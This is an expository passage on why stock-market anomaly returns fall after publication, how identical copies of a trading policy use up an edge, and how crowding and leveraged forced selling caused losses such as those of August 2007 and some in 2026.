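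Falck and colleagues compared the Sharpe ratios of strategies in the original US samples with those of the same strategies abroad, using foreign data that began between 1996 and 2007 and ended in 2018. The foreign ratios were about 90% lower. Much of this gap arises because foreign markets have fewer stocks, so good and bad luck with individual companies cancels out less. In the simplest case, a Sharpe ratio is proportional to the square root of the number of stocks, so a strategy that moves from 3,000 stocks to 500 would lose 59% of its ratio even if it predicted returns just as well.

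After adjusting for this, Falck and colleagues found that the ratios were 25% to 50% lower abroad, similar to the fall in the United States after publication. If copying was rare in these markets, luck and national differences can evidently cause a fall of that size. That assumption is doubtful, because the foreign data mostly cover years when the strategies were already public. Accounting rules and regulations also differ between countries, so a pattern that was real in the United States may never have existed elsewhere.

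### Signs of overfitting

*Overfitting* means adjusting a rule to fit accidents in the data that will not happen again. Falck and colleagues looked for features that would predict which strategies would lose the most. Six of their measures were signs of overfitting and four described how easy a strategy was to copy. They also included the year of publication, which could reflect either cause.

The year explained 30% of the differences between strategies. The signs of overfitting explained another 15%, and the measures of easy copying added almost nothing. One useful warning sign was a sharp drop in a strategy's Sharpe ratio when Falck and colleagues removed the most influential 0.1% of the observations. Strategies that traded larger companies also lost somewhat more, as expected if big investors were copying them, but company size hardly improved the predictions.

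This is evidence that luck matters, but it does not show that copying matters less. Falck and colleagues were explaining why some strategies fell further than others, not the average fall. Suppose copying takes 30% from every strategy, and luck takes between 0% and 30%, averaging 15%. Luck then explains all of the differences between strategies, but only a third of the average loss. Falck and colleagues also measured copying indirectly, by how easily investors could have traded on a strategy, without knowing how many had.

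Data on strategies that firms launched give a more direct measure. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares their simulated records before launch with their live results, and measures crowding by the number of similar strategies launched in the same year. On average, returns fell no more for strategies launched in crowded years than for others. The largest falls were in strategies launched after an unusually good run for their kind. Returns dropped by more than 3% on average in the two-fifths with the strongest runs, and improved slightly in the fifth with the weakest.

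The obvious explanation for the disappointment after launch is that firms launch products when the past record looks best, which is often when it contains the most luck. Another possibility, based on Penasse's argument, is that a good run occurs because money is flowing into a type of strategy and pushing up the prices of the stocks it holds. In that case, copying caused both the run and the disappointment. The number of launches is a poor measure of the amount of money involved, since one large fund can move prices more than ten small ones.

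### What the shape of a decline can reveal

If luck and copying make returns decline in different ways, the shape of the decline might reveal the cause. Lee (2025), in *Not All Factors Crowd Equally*, tried this with a model in which traders discover a strategy at a steady rate and share a fixed amount of profit. The model gave this curve for alpha after t years:

α(t) = K / (1 + λt)

K is the starting alpha and λ is the rate at which new traders arrive. Alpha falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Lee fitted the curve to the Sharpe ratio of momentum, measured over rolling three-year periods from 1995 to 2024. The curve accounted for 65% of the variation, compared with 61% for an exponential curve and 51% for a straight line. Lee took this as support for the model.

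Lee also trained the model on data up to 2015. It predicted an average Sharpe ratio of 0.30 for momentum in the following years, but the actual figure was 0.15. Lee concluded that crowding had sped up, and noted that the errors had grown along with trading in exchange-traded funds that follow such strategies.

In a 2026 revision, Lee withdrew these conclusions. In the corrected model, N competing traders reduce an edge of a to a/(N + 1). If a strategy starts with an edge of 100 and the number of traders rises from one to four, the remaining edge falls from 50 to 20. It falls by the same amount if there is only ever one trader and the original edge shrinks from 100 to 40. A shrinking opportunity could produce exactly the same decline as new traders in every case, so no amount of return data can distinguish the two causes, however well the curve fits.

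Lee also retested whether returns below the fitted curve are a sign of crowding. In simulated data with no crowding, months marked as crowded still had more large losses than other months, by 3.5 to 6.8 percentage points on average. This happens because a bad month lowers the recent Sharpe ratio, which makes the strategy look crowded in the same month. The evidence from exchange-traded funds was also weak, because two series that both trend over time will often be correlated, and trading volume does not show who owns a fund. In new data on a momentum fund and a value fund, Lee found no reliable link between growth in trading and the supposed signal.

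To detect copying, researchers need information about what investors hold or trade. McLean and Pontiff found that short selling grew after publication and that published strategies began to move together. Luck would not cause either change. This is good evidence that investors copied the strategies, but it doesn't show how much the copying reduced returns.

### A range for the share due to copying

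Copying probably caused between a fifth and seven-tenths of the fall after publication, or roughly 12 to 41 of McLean and Pontiff's 58 points. This range includes copying by traders who found a pattern themselves, and copying that became worthwhile only when trading got cheaper.

The upper figure comes from assuming that luck accounts for only 17 points, as in the yearly test of strong mined strategies, and copying for the rest. The lower figure is more of a judgement. The regressions cannot rule out an effect of zero, but the changes in short selling and in how returns move together make zero hard to believe. A reasonable central estimate is that publication alone accounts for a third of the fall, though the close match between published and mined predictors suggests that the true share may be smaller.

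A randomised experiment could narrow this range. Researchers could find 200 unpublished predictors with similar records, publish a random 100, and keep the other 100 secret. Luck and changes in the market would affect both groups about equally, so any lasting difference in returns would be due to publication.

If the predictors were independent and their returns were as noisy as those in Chen and colleagues' data, the difference between the two groups after five years would have a standard error of about 6 basis points a month. For predictors that started at 60 basis points, a 32% drop due to publication would produce a difference of 19 basis points, which would be easy to detect. If the drop were only 15%, the difference would be 9 basis points, and the researchers would need about 20 years of data to be confident of it. Correlations between the predictors could make the test less precise.

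Traders might still discover some of the secret predictors. To measure the effect of copying, the researchers would also need to control how much money was traded on each predictor, for example by having cooperating funds trade a random selection of them in known amounts. The experiment would have to run in a market where predictors still earn something. Among larger US companies, Chen and Welch's median anomaly has earned only 7 basis points a month since 2006, which leaves very little return for copying to reduce.

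## How copies of a strategy use up its edge

Return data alone are not enough to determine how much copying lowers a strategy's returns, but a small model can illustrate how it does so. The model below uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and they do not describe any real strategy.

Suppose a signal picks out slightly mispriced stocks every month. An investor who trades on it alone, in amounts too small to move prices, earns an edge of a = 60 basis points on each dollar traded. Now let N copies of the policy each trade an amount q, in millions of dollars. Together they trade Nq, and every million lowers the edge by b basis points because of price impact. The *residual edge* is the return still available per unit traded after all the copies have moved the price:

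residual edge = a − bNq

If b is 0.1, $100 million of trading removes 10 basis points. A strategy's *capacity* is the amount of money it can absorb before its edge disappears. Here the capacity is a/b, or $600 million, and all the copies share it.

Each copy also takes risk. The model puts a price on this of cq²/2, with c = 1, which is the sum the trader would give up to be rid of the risk. It grows with the square of q because doubling a position quadruples the variance of its profit. A copy's profit, counting the risk as a cost, is therefore:

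profit = q(a − bNq) − cq²/2

One basis point on $1 million is $100, so the profits below are in hundreds of dollars a month.

### A policy trained where nobody else trades

In a simple backtest, past prices do not react to the simulated trades, so b has no effect and the policy's profit appears to be aq − cq²/2. Trading another million adds a to the return and cq to the cost of risk, so the backtest profit is highest at q = a/c, or $60 million. At that size it is 60 × 60 − 60²/2 = 1,800, or $180,000 a month.

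Suppose five investors run this policy and each trades $60 million. Their combined $300 million cuts the edge from 60 basis points to 30. Each still gains $180,000 on average, but that is just enough to compensate for the risk, so profit after adjusting for risk is zero. With ten investors, the edge falls to zero. With fifteen, it is −30 basis points because their buying pushes prices above fair value.

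Each copy's profit is 1,800 − 360N, so every new user costs every existing user $36,000 a month. A live trial with one copy would earn 1,440, a fifth less than the backtest predicted. The strategy would look good, with trading costs somewhat higher than expected. The trial would not show that a fifth user will bring everyone's profit to zero.

### Copies that respond to the price

A better policy would look at the current price and trade less when the edge is thinner. Each copy would then stop trading when the edge on another million only just paid for the extra risk:

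a − bNq = cq

Solving for q gives q = a/(c + bN). The residual edge is cq = ac/(c + bN), and the profit is cq²/2. The table compares these copies with the ones that always trade $60 million.

| Copies | Edge, fixed size | Profit, fixed size | Edge, responsive | Profit, responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 1,440 | 54.5 | 1,488 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 800 |
| 10 | 0 | −1,800 | 30 | 450 |
| 15 | −30 | −3,600 | 24 | 288 |

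The *feedback strength*, k = bN/c, measures how strongly the copies together reduce the edge they act on. It is 0.5 with five copies and 1 with ten. Copies of a fixed size leave an edge of a(1 − k), which reaches zero at k = 1 and then turns negative. Responsive copies leave an edge of a/(1 + k), which keeps shrinking as k grows but never reaches zero.

Responding to the price therefore prevents losses but does not restore the profit shown in the backtest. With fifteen copies, each earns about a sixth of that profit. The formula assumes that the copies have already found the right size for the edge that results from their combined trading. Copies that retrain on their own results may or may not settle at that size, depending on k.

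### The cost that copies impose on one another

Responsive copies still trade more than is best for them as a group. With five copies trading $40 million each, another million earns its owner 40 basis points and adds an equal risk cost, so the owner has no reason to trade more or less. But the extra million also lowers the edge by 0.1 basis points on all $200 million already traded, which costs the five copies a combined $2,000.

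A trader who accounts for this effect on their own position will trade a little less, and their best size is q = a/(c + b(N + 1)). A single owner of all five copies would account for the effect on every position and choose q = a/(c + 2bN).

| Five copies | Size of each ($ million) | Edge (basis points) | Profit per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores its own impact | 40 | 40 | 800 |
| Each counts its own impact | 37.5 | 41.25 | 843.75 |
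| One owner sets every size | 30 | 45 | 900 |

Traders who account only for their own impact recover less than half of the difference, because four-fifths of the damage falls on others. The waste grows with the number of copies. If traders ignore their own impact, five copies earn 11% less than they would under a single owner, ten earn 25% less, and fifteen earn 36% less. A company that sells one trading model to many funds could in principle act as the single owner by limiting how much each customer trades.

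*On the Size of the Active Management Industry* (Pastor and Stambaugh, 2010) uses the same straight-line relationship for fund management as a whole. The return that active funds earn above an index is a minus b times their share of all invested money. The paper starts with investors who do not mind risk (c = 0). A single investor would then stop at the size that gives the highest total profit, but many competing investors keep adding money until the expected extra return is zero. The competitive industry ends up exactly twice as large, which in the example here means $600 million instead of $300 million, and no profit instead of $900,000 a month.

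### Where new copies stop arriving

So far the number of copies has been fixed. In practice, people start using a strategy when it looks profitable and stay away when it does not. Suppose that running a copy costs a fixed amount F each month for data, staff and computing. New copies will arrive until the profit of each one, cq²/2, has dropped to F. At that point q = √(2F/c), and since the residual edge is cq:

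residual edge = √(2cF)

The formula no longer includes the original edge, a. If F is 450, or $45,000 a month, the edge settles at 30 basis points for any strategy worth copying. A strategy that starts at 40 basis points attracts about three copies and loses a quarter of its edge. One that starts at 60 attracts ten and loses half, and one that starts at 100 attracts about 23 and loses 70%. If a strategy starts below 30, nobody copies it, so its edge doesn't decay.

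This is one reason the strongest anomalies might fall furthest, but it only partly fits the data. McLean and Pontiff found that strong and weak predictors lost about the same *share* of their returns, roughly 55%, whereas a common floor implies that strong ones lose a much larger share. A fixed number of copies fits better, since every strategy loses about 55% when k = 1.2. Strong anomalies may also have higher floors because they tend to involve stocks that are risky to trade. But to leave 45 basis points on a predictor that started at 100, and 13 on one that started at 30, cF would have to be about twelve times larger for the first. Luck in the original samples is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern.

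The model does better at explaining why returns stop falling before they reach zero. If each dollar traded also costs t basis points in spreads and fees, the floor on the return before costs rises to t + √(2cF). When fixed costs and risk are small, this floor is close to t, as in Chen and Velikov's calculation for a typical strategy. The formula also implies lower returns in large companies' shares because they are cheap to trade, and Chen and Welch did find lower returns in those shares.

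Some edge can survive even if traders do not mind risk. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2025), the revised version of the crowding paper, drops the risk cost and has each trader account for their own price impact. Each trader's profit is then inversely proportional to (N + 1)², where N is the number of traders, so going from one trader to four cuts it by 84%. A fixed entry cost limits how many traders enter. In Lee's numerical example, two traders each earn 0.111 before an entry cost of 0.1, but a third would reduce each trader's profit to 0.063, so no third trader enters.

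F may be the important quantity for learned policies, because training a model can be expensive but running another copy is often cheap. If F drops a hundredfold, from 450 to 4.5, the floor drops tenfold, from 30 basis points to 3, and the number of copies rises from 10 to 190. Each copy then earns $450 a month before its fixed cost. An owner who paid for the training could not recover the money by trading alongside them, and would have to keep the model secret or charge for it. A licence fee adds to the customer's F, which also raises the floor.

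### Why prices cannot reveal everything

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives the classic argument for a floor of this kind. In its model, traders can pay to learn something about an asset's future value. Those who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so the others can learn some of the news by watching the price. They cannot learn all of it, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price.

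As more traders pay for information about an asset, its price reflects more of that information, and the information becomes less worth buying. This stops when informed and uninformed traders are equally well off after accounting for the cost of the information. The price is still somewhat wrong at that point, which Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Informed traders profit from the remaining error, and this compensates them for acquiring the information.

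Without the random supply, the price would reveal everything the informed traders knew, so each of them would do better to stop paying for information and watch the price instead. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and paying would be worthwhile again. Neither situation could last, so the market would have no equilibrium.

One of their results closely resembles the absence of a from the formula for the floor. When supply becomes more random, informed traders have more to gain, so more people pay for the information. The added informed trading exactly cancels the extra noise, and the price is as informative as before. The price does become more informative when information is cheaper or traders are more willing to take risks, just as a lower F or a lower c reduces the residual edge. The parallel is limited because the small model has no uninformed traders who learn from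 the price.

### One growing fund instead of many copies

A strategy can also lose its edge without being copied, if one fund that runs it attracts more money. Ten copies trading $30 million each put the same pressure on prices as one fund trading $300 million. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models this case.

Suppose a manager charges a 1% fee and can beat an index by 3% a year before fees and trading costs. Trading costs take 1% of the fund's value when it has $100 million, 2% when it has $200 million, and so on. Investors will add money until the fund reaches $200 million, where the 2% in trading costs and the 1% fee use up the whole 3%. If the manager could beat the index by 4%, the fund would grow to $300 million. Investors would still earn only the index return, but the manager's fees would rise from $2 million to $3 million.

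In this model, skill shows up in the fund's size and the manager's income, but not in investors' returns. Investors judge skill from past returns, so a good year brings in new money, and the new money removes the reason to expect another good year. Berk and Green also let the manager put surplus money in the index. In the example, the manager with 3% skill would do best to trade with only $150 million. The fund would then grow to $225 million, with the other $75 million in the index, and earn $2.25 million in fees.

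Berk and Green's 2004 model helps explain how a strategy can work well while the people who buy it late gain nothing. When Berk and Green (2002) fitted a working-paper version of the model to data on fund flows and survival, the results were consistent with about 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the 2004 model mishandles what happens when investment gains and losses move a fund away from its best size.

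The manager in Berk and Green's model keeps the profit because nobody else has the same skill. The profit from a policy that anyone can copy goes instead to whoever controls access to it. If nobody controls access, competition reduces the profit until it only covers the cost of running a copy.

### Evidence from mutual funds

If many funds pursue the same opportunities, each fund's return should fall as their combined size grows, even if its own size stays the same. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, tested this on 3,126 US funds that try to beat the stock market. They compared each fund with its own record at other times, so differences in skill between funds would not distort the result.

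Between 1993 and 2011, when these funds' share of the US stock market rose by one percentage point, the average fund's return before fees fell by almost 40 basis points a year relative to its benchmark. In data going back to 1979, the fall was about 20 basis points. The effect was stronger for funds that traded often or held small companies, as expected if price impact is the cause.

The effect of a fund's own size was less clear. In the estimate designed to avoid statistical bias, returns were about 2.5 basis points a year lower for each extra $100 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pástor and colleagues point out that combined size should matter more than individual size if funds follow the same strategy, and less if their strategies are unrelated. In the small model, a million dollars traded by another copy reduces a copy's edge as much as a million of its own.

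They also estimated the return a fund would earn on its first dollar if no other funds existed, which is close to *a*. For the average fund, this rose from 24 basis points a month in 1979 to 42 in 2011, apparently because newer funds were more skilled. Actual performance did not improve, while the funds' share of the market grew from 2.4% to 16.8%. If each percentage point of market share lowers returns by 20 basis points a year, that growth would lower them by about 24 basis points a month, slightly more than the 18 that better skill added.

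The main weakness of this evidence is that the industry grew for most of the period, so anything else that changed gradually could be responsible. Adding a simple time trend to the regression made the estimated effect of industry size larger, which is reassuring but does not rule out less regular changes. Adams, Hayunga and Mansi also objected that errors in a few observations produced the result. In reply, *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management* (Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues, 2021) removed about 3% of the data as possibly unsuitable and used methods that give less weight to extreme values. The effect of industry size remained, and several estimates also showed a clear effect of a fund's own size.

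These funds were competitors with overlapping ideas, not exact copies. The benchmark-adjusted returns of two funds of the same type had an average correlation of only 0.15. The study is therefore good evidence that investors use up shared opportunities, but it cannot be used to estimate b for identical policies.

Di Mascio and colleagues found a similar effect for individual stocks. They used the number of analysts covering a company as a rough measure of how many informed investors were competing to trade its stock. They used the closeness of the analysts' price targets to measure how similar those investors' information was. A one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with a drop of nearly 40% in the alpha that fund managers earned in the first three months after buying.

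### What the model leaves out

Price impact may grow with the square root of the amount traded, a common alternative to the straight-line model. The first copies would then reduce the edge more, and later ones less. If $600 million of trading still removes all 60 basis points, five fixed-size copies would leave an edge of about 18 basis points, compared with 30 under the straight-line model, and fifteen would leave about −13, compared with −30. *Skill and Profit in Active Management* (Stambaugh, 2019) cites evidence from large portfolio trades that a straight line fits only slightly worse than a square root.

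In the model, every copy is also equally good at finding the edge and never improves. Stambaugh studies what happens when some managers become better at spotting mispriced stocks. In simulations that match several features of the fund industry, managers who improve earn more if they are 25% or 50% of the total. If 90% improve, all managers earn less, including those who improved, because their more accurate trading leaves little mispricing. Total industry profit falls in all three cases. An upgrade that helps one user of a trading model could therefore hurt all users once nearly all of them have it.

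The assumption that all copies trade at once and get the same price also leaves out speed. Real traders with the same information have a reason to race. Di Mascio and colleagues found that managers with more competitors placed larger orders in the first three months and smaller ones later. A race favours the fastest copy and may use up most of the edge before slower copies can trade. Copies that differ from one another would also compete less than the identical ones assumed here.

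Lastly, nobody in the model ever has to sell. The edge shrinks as copies arrive and then stays constant. Real investors who copy a strategy hold the same stocks, often with borrowed money, and a large one who has to sell quickly can cause losses for all the others.

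## Crowding and sudden losses

Investors who trade with borrowed money sometimes have to sell, and if they hold the same positions they may all have to sell at once. Copying can therefore also harm a strategy by making its rare losses larger, even while its average return holds up. A strategy that makes 0.5% in each of 119 months and loses 12% in the next still averages almost 0.4% a month, but an investor could not have predicted the loss from the first 119 months of returns.

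### How one fund's loss spreads

Suppose five funds run the same long-short strategy. Each has $100 million of its clients' money and borrows to hold $400 million of stocks and short another $400 million. Its *leverage*, the total size of its positions relative to its capital, is 8:1. The lenders allow no more, so a fund that loses $1 million must close $4 million of positions on each side. To do this, it sells stocks it holds and buys back stocks it has shorted. Suppose closing $100 million on each side moves prices enough to cost anyone with the same positions 1%, or $4 million for a fund of this size.

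Now one fund loses $10 million on mortgage bonds, which have nothing to do with the strategy. To satisfy its lenders, it closes $40 million on each side. This moves prices by 0.4%, so each of the other four funds loses $1.6 million and has to close $6.4 million. The first fund also closes a little more, which brings the second round to $31 million. That moves prices again and sets off a third round of $24 million.

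The rounds keep shrinking, and the selling dies out once the funds have closed about $168 million. By then, the four funds that never owned a mortgage bond have each lost about 6.5% of their capital. The same $10 million loss does much more damage when more funds hold the positions:

| Funds with the same positions | Closed on each side ($ million) | Price move | Loss of each other fund |
|---|---|---|---|
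| 1 | 47 | 0.5% | none |
| 3 | 74 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 168 | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 806 | 8.1% | 28% |

Each dollar of forced selling leads each fund to sell about 16 cents more. With five funds, that adds up to about 80 cents, so each round of selling is smaller than the last. With seven, it adds up to more than a dollar, so the rounds grow until the funds have cut their positions enough to slow the process. In a quiet month, a strategy with seven funds would look much like one with five.

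Leverage matters even more than the number of funds. If all five funds had leverage of 4:1, the same mortgage loss would cost the others only about 0.5%. A fund that borrows less has smaller positions to lose money on and has to sell less for each dollar it loses.

Real funds have different lenders and different rules for cutting risk, so some can wait, or even buy, while others sell. Copies of a single policy may share both their positions and their rule for selling, which would leave fewer buyers when prices fall.

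### The losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost money very quickly. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%. Nearly all the funds were quantitative, meaning they used computer models to buy some stocks and short others, and they were supposed to be safe from swings in the overall market. They lost heavily on August 7 and 8, while the US stock market rose.

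The funds did not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple, similar strategy. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better, with larger positions in the stocks that moved most. It profits when prices reverse and loses when they keep moving in the same direction, as they do when a large investor spends several days selling the same stocks. The simulation is therefore both a rough stand-in for the real funds and a way to detect forced selling.

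The table gives the simulated returns, before trading costs. In the first row, each $100 of capital supports $100 of stocks held and $100 shorted. In the second, it supports $400 on each side.

| | August 7 | August 8 | August 9 | August 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage of 2:1 | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| Leverage of 8:1 | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

A fund with leverage of 8:1 that kept the same dollar positions all week would have lost less than 2% of its capital, while one that sold everything at Thursday's close would have lost about 25%. But the first fund might not have been able to keep its positions, because by Thursday evening its losses would have raised its leverage to almost 11:1, possibly more than its lenders would have allowed.

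Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or bank trading desk, probably one losing money on mortgage-related investments, quickly sold its stock portfolio to raise cash or cut risk. This hurt every fund with similar positions, and many of them cut their own positions on August 8 and 9. The rebound on the 10th supports this account, because prices would probably have stayed down if the funds' models had stopped working or the companies had lost value. The simulated losses were also largest in small and medium-sized companies, which attracted such funds most because the biggest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade.

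The gradual decline in the strategy's returns may have made the crash worse by leading funds to take on the leverage that made forced selling so damaging. The strategy's average daily return, before costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To keep earning the 1998 return, a fund would have had to raise its leverage from 2:1 to almost 9:1. Khandani and Lo think many funds did borrow more as returns fell.

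Little in the past data suggested that such a loss was likely. Measured against the strategy's 2006 volatility, the loss from August 7 to 9 was 7.6 standard deviations, which should essentially never happen if returns follow a bell curve. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and other bond traders. At that time, fewer firms traded both bonds and stocks, less money was invested in these stock strategies, and the funds may have borrowed less.

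In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo studied several well-known predictors and records of individual trades. Portfolios that bought cheap stocks had fallen steadily during July, while those that bought recent winners had risen, which suggests that some funds were already selling. A simulated market-maker, which profits by trading with people in a hurry to buy or sell, lost money in the week of August 6. Khandani and Lo infer that real market-makers withdrew from August 8, just as the funds most needed someone to trade with.

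Both papers describe their conclusions as tentative. The authors had no records of who sold or why, and a simulated strategy can lose money on days when real funds do not. Still, forced selling explains the timing, the kind of fund affected and the quick rebound better than a sudden failure of many separate models would.

### Why traders cannot see the crowd

In their 2007 paper, Khandani and Lo assumed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even the traders involved might not have understood the wider situation.

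Stein (2009) argues in *Presidential Address* that this is a general problem. In many strategies, which Stein calls "unanchored", traders cannot know how many others are entering the same trade at the same time. One example is buying stocks because they have recently risen. Other people's buying pushes those stocks up further, which makes them look more attractive. By contrast, a trader who buys a bond contract in London and sells it in Frankfurt has an anchor, because the shrinking price gap shows when to stop.

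The price-responsive copies in the earlier model could observe how much edge was left, but momentum traders see only that the price has risen. They cannot tell whether the rise came from good news that the market has not fully absorbed or from buying by thousands of other momentum traders.

Stein's second concern is leverage. Funds choose how much to borrow by weighing their own risks and rewards, but their forced sales also hurt others. In the five-fund example, if one of the four funds without mortgage bonds lowers its leverage from 8:1 to 4:1, the loss to each of the other three falls from about 6.5% to about 4.5%. The fund that borrows less gives up roughly half its profit in normal times and isn't paid for protecting the others, so it has too little reason to do so. Stein concludes that rules on how much capital traders must hold can help in some cases.

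### Measuring crowding from prices and orders

Researchers cannot see most of what arbitrageurs borrow, short or hold from day to day, so Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, look for signs of arbitrageurs' trading in stock prices. If many investors buy the same group of stocks in the same weeks, those stocks should rise and fall together more than their businesses alone would explain.

Each month, Lou and Polk rank US stocks by their returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month. They take the top tenth, which a momentum investor would buy, and the bottom tenth, which a momentum investor would short. They then remove the part of each stock's weekly returns explained by its industry, the overall market, company size and cheapness. *Comomentum* is the average correlation between what remains of each stock's return and the return of the rest of its group. It averaged 0.092 from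 1965 to 2011 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241.

When comomentum was in its highest fifth, momentum returns over the next year were 12.7 percentage points lower than when it was in its lowest fifth. They were about 13 points lower again in the second year. Returns were also more volatile, and more prone to large losses than to large gains. In these data, crowding therefore went with lower average returns as well as bigger rare losses, though the damage could take two years to appear.

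Several checks suggest that comomentum measures professional trading. It tends to be higher after momentum has done well and when hedge funds have more money. It does not predict momentum returns between 1927 and 1964, when few institutions owned stocks. Since 1980, it has predicted later losses better for stocks with higher institutional ownership. But comomentum has barely risen over the decades, despite the huge growth of hedge funds. Lou and Polk suggest that markets have become easier to trade in, so each dollar moves prices less. They also accept that some unknown risk might explain the pattern.

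They found the opposite for strategies that buy cheap stocks. When those stocks moved together unusually closely, later returns were higher. The difference fits Stein's argument, because investors who buy a cheap stock make it less cheap, which weakens the signal to buy. Momentum buying strengthens the signal and can push a price well above what the company is worth. The danger of copying may therefore depend on whether the copies' actions weaken or strengthen the signal they follow.

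In *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020), Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues measured crowding from trades. They calculated which stocks a momentum investor would buy and sell each day, assuming the investor adjusted slowly to save on costs, and checked whether more people were buying or selling those stocks. One dataset covered most trades in about 1,600 US stocks from 2011 to 2018. The other covered large orders from institutions between 1999 and 2014, which made up about a tenth of all trading.

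Momentum trading accounted for 1% to 2% of the imbalance between buying and selling, but the link was statistically clear. The link had grown since 2012 in the market-wide data, while in the institutional orders it was noisy but stable. These results are only weakly inconsistent, because the institutional data end two years after the rise began. For strategies based on cheapness or company size, the signal was weaker in the market-wide data, especially for size, and almost absent in the institutional orders.

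Surprisingly, when a momentum strategy would buy a stock, the trades in the market-wide data leaned slightly towards selling. Volpati and colleagues think this is because momentum investors usually post an offer and wait for someone else to accept it, while the data label each trade as a buy or a sale according to what the person accepting did. The institutional orders, which record whether the investor wanted to buy or sell, leaned towards buying.

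Volpati and colleagues also estimated that the cost of moving prices had risen to about the same level as the profit from standard momentum. This is evidence that crowding erodes ordinary returns, but not much evidence about crashes. Several of them worked at a hedge fund, and they reported that other versions of momentum were less crowded and still profitable.

### Evidence against a simple link

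Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke measured crowding from institutions' holdings and reached a different conclusion. According to Lee's summary, their evidence was inconsistent with crowding being a general cause of momentum's large losses. Both findings could be right if crowding is dangerous only in certain conditions, such as when investors have borrowed heavily. Holdings data also tend to miss short positions and borrowing, which matter a great deal in forced selling. But comomentum is an indirect measure too, and can rise for reasons other than copying, as it did in 2008 when investors sold bank shares. Still, leaving out 2008 and 2009 hardly changes Lou and Polk's main result.

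Predicting the losses is harder still. Lee tested whether recent returns unusually far below a fitted decay curve could forecast large monthly losses in eight US strategies between 2015 and 2024. Adding this signal to a simple forecast made it slightly worse, and the combined forecast did worse than one based only on how often such losses had happened in the past.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* found no direct effect of crowding on average decay across 1,726 commercial strategies. But in the first six months after launch, strategies with strong past records kept more of their advantage if firms had launched many similar ones that year. The study estimates that about 5% of a better past return carried over in a year with ten similar launches, and about 30% in a year with 105. This looks more like a benefit of crowding than a harm, perhaps because new money was pushing up prices,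 but it was gone at twelve months.

These results are a reason to doubt that every crowded strategy earns less, but they are weak evidence about sudden losses. The study tested crowding using average returns. It looked at rare losses separately, without comparing crowded and uncrowded launches. Average losses on the worst 5% of days grew after launch for 51% of strategies, about what chance would produce. Forced selling could also have caused large losses on a few days without changing the averages much.

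The evidence suggests that crowding makes large losses possible but does not cause them by itself. In the five-fund example, nothing happens until someone loses money elsewhere. So even an accurate measure of crowding could be a poor guide to when the next crash will come.

### When trades offset each other

Copies of one strategy push prices in the same direction, but different strategies often trade in opposite directions. If a stock is cheap and has been falling, a value investor may want to buy $10 million of it while a momentum investor wants to sell $6 million. Their trades partly cancel, leaving $4 million of net buying to move the price. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal studied this effect and, according to Lee, found that trading on several stock traits can reduce the cost of price impact.

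Funds' trades can offset each other substantially when their signals are unrelated. Suppose four funds each want to trade $10 million of a stock. If they use the same signal, they trade $40 million in one direction. If their signals are unrelated and each fund is equally likely to buy or sell, the typical imbalance is about $20 million. With a hundred funds, the typical imbalance would be about $100 million, compared with $1 billion if they all used the same signal. Counting the funds that run similar-looking software could therefore greatly overstate the pressure on prices if the funds use different signals.

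Offsetting can help during forced selling too. A fund that sells cheap stocks and buys back the recent winners it had shorted hurts value investors but helps momentum investors, which may be why the two strategies moved in opposite directions in July 2007. Offsetting doesn't help when funds have to close both kinds of position, or when strategies that look different hold the same stocks.

### Hedge-fund losses in 2026

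Goldman Sachs, a bank that lends to hedge funds and processes their trades, tracks three groups: fund managers who pick stocks themselves, funds that follow systematic rules, and funds that combine many strategies. All three groups fell more than 0.8% on the same day three times in 2026, on February 4, July 28 and October 15. That had not happened between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

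On October 15, the stock pickers lost 0.9%, and the other two groups lost about 1% each. Stock pickers who focused on Asia lost 2.6%. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that funds had been net sellers of Goldman's basket of about 100 AI-related stocks on every trading day from October 8 to 14. Goldman's notes described funds closing both long and short positions, as they do when cutting risk. Bruno Schneller, whose firm invests in hedge funds, called it the unwinding of a crowded trade, and said that much of the industry had been betting on the same theme even when portfolios looked different on paper.

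This was much milder than August 2007, and forced selling is only part of the explanation. High US inflation had made further interest-rate increases seem more likely, which gave investors a good reason to value AI companies less. South Korea's main stock index fell 8% on October 15, so funds that owned Asian technology shares would have lost money even if no other fund had sold. AsiaOne gives no cause for the losses on February 4 and July 28.

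The crowded positions in October were in AI companies' shares. This is not evidence that strategies run by AI crowd together, because people can crowd into AI shares without using AI to choose them. To test whether AI makes crowding worse, researchers would need to know which funds used it and whether those funds' trades were more alike than other funds'.

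## Retraining on a world the model has changed

When a trading model performs poorly, its owner usually retrains it on newer data. If many copies are running, that data includes the effects of their trades. If the copies used up most of the edge in the past month, the retrained models trade less, the edge recovers, and the next models trade more. Performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes their own data, gives a condition under which these swings die out.

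### Models that change their own data

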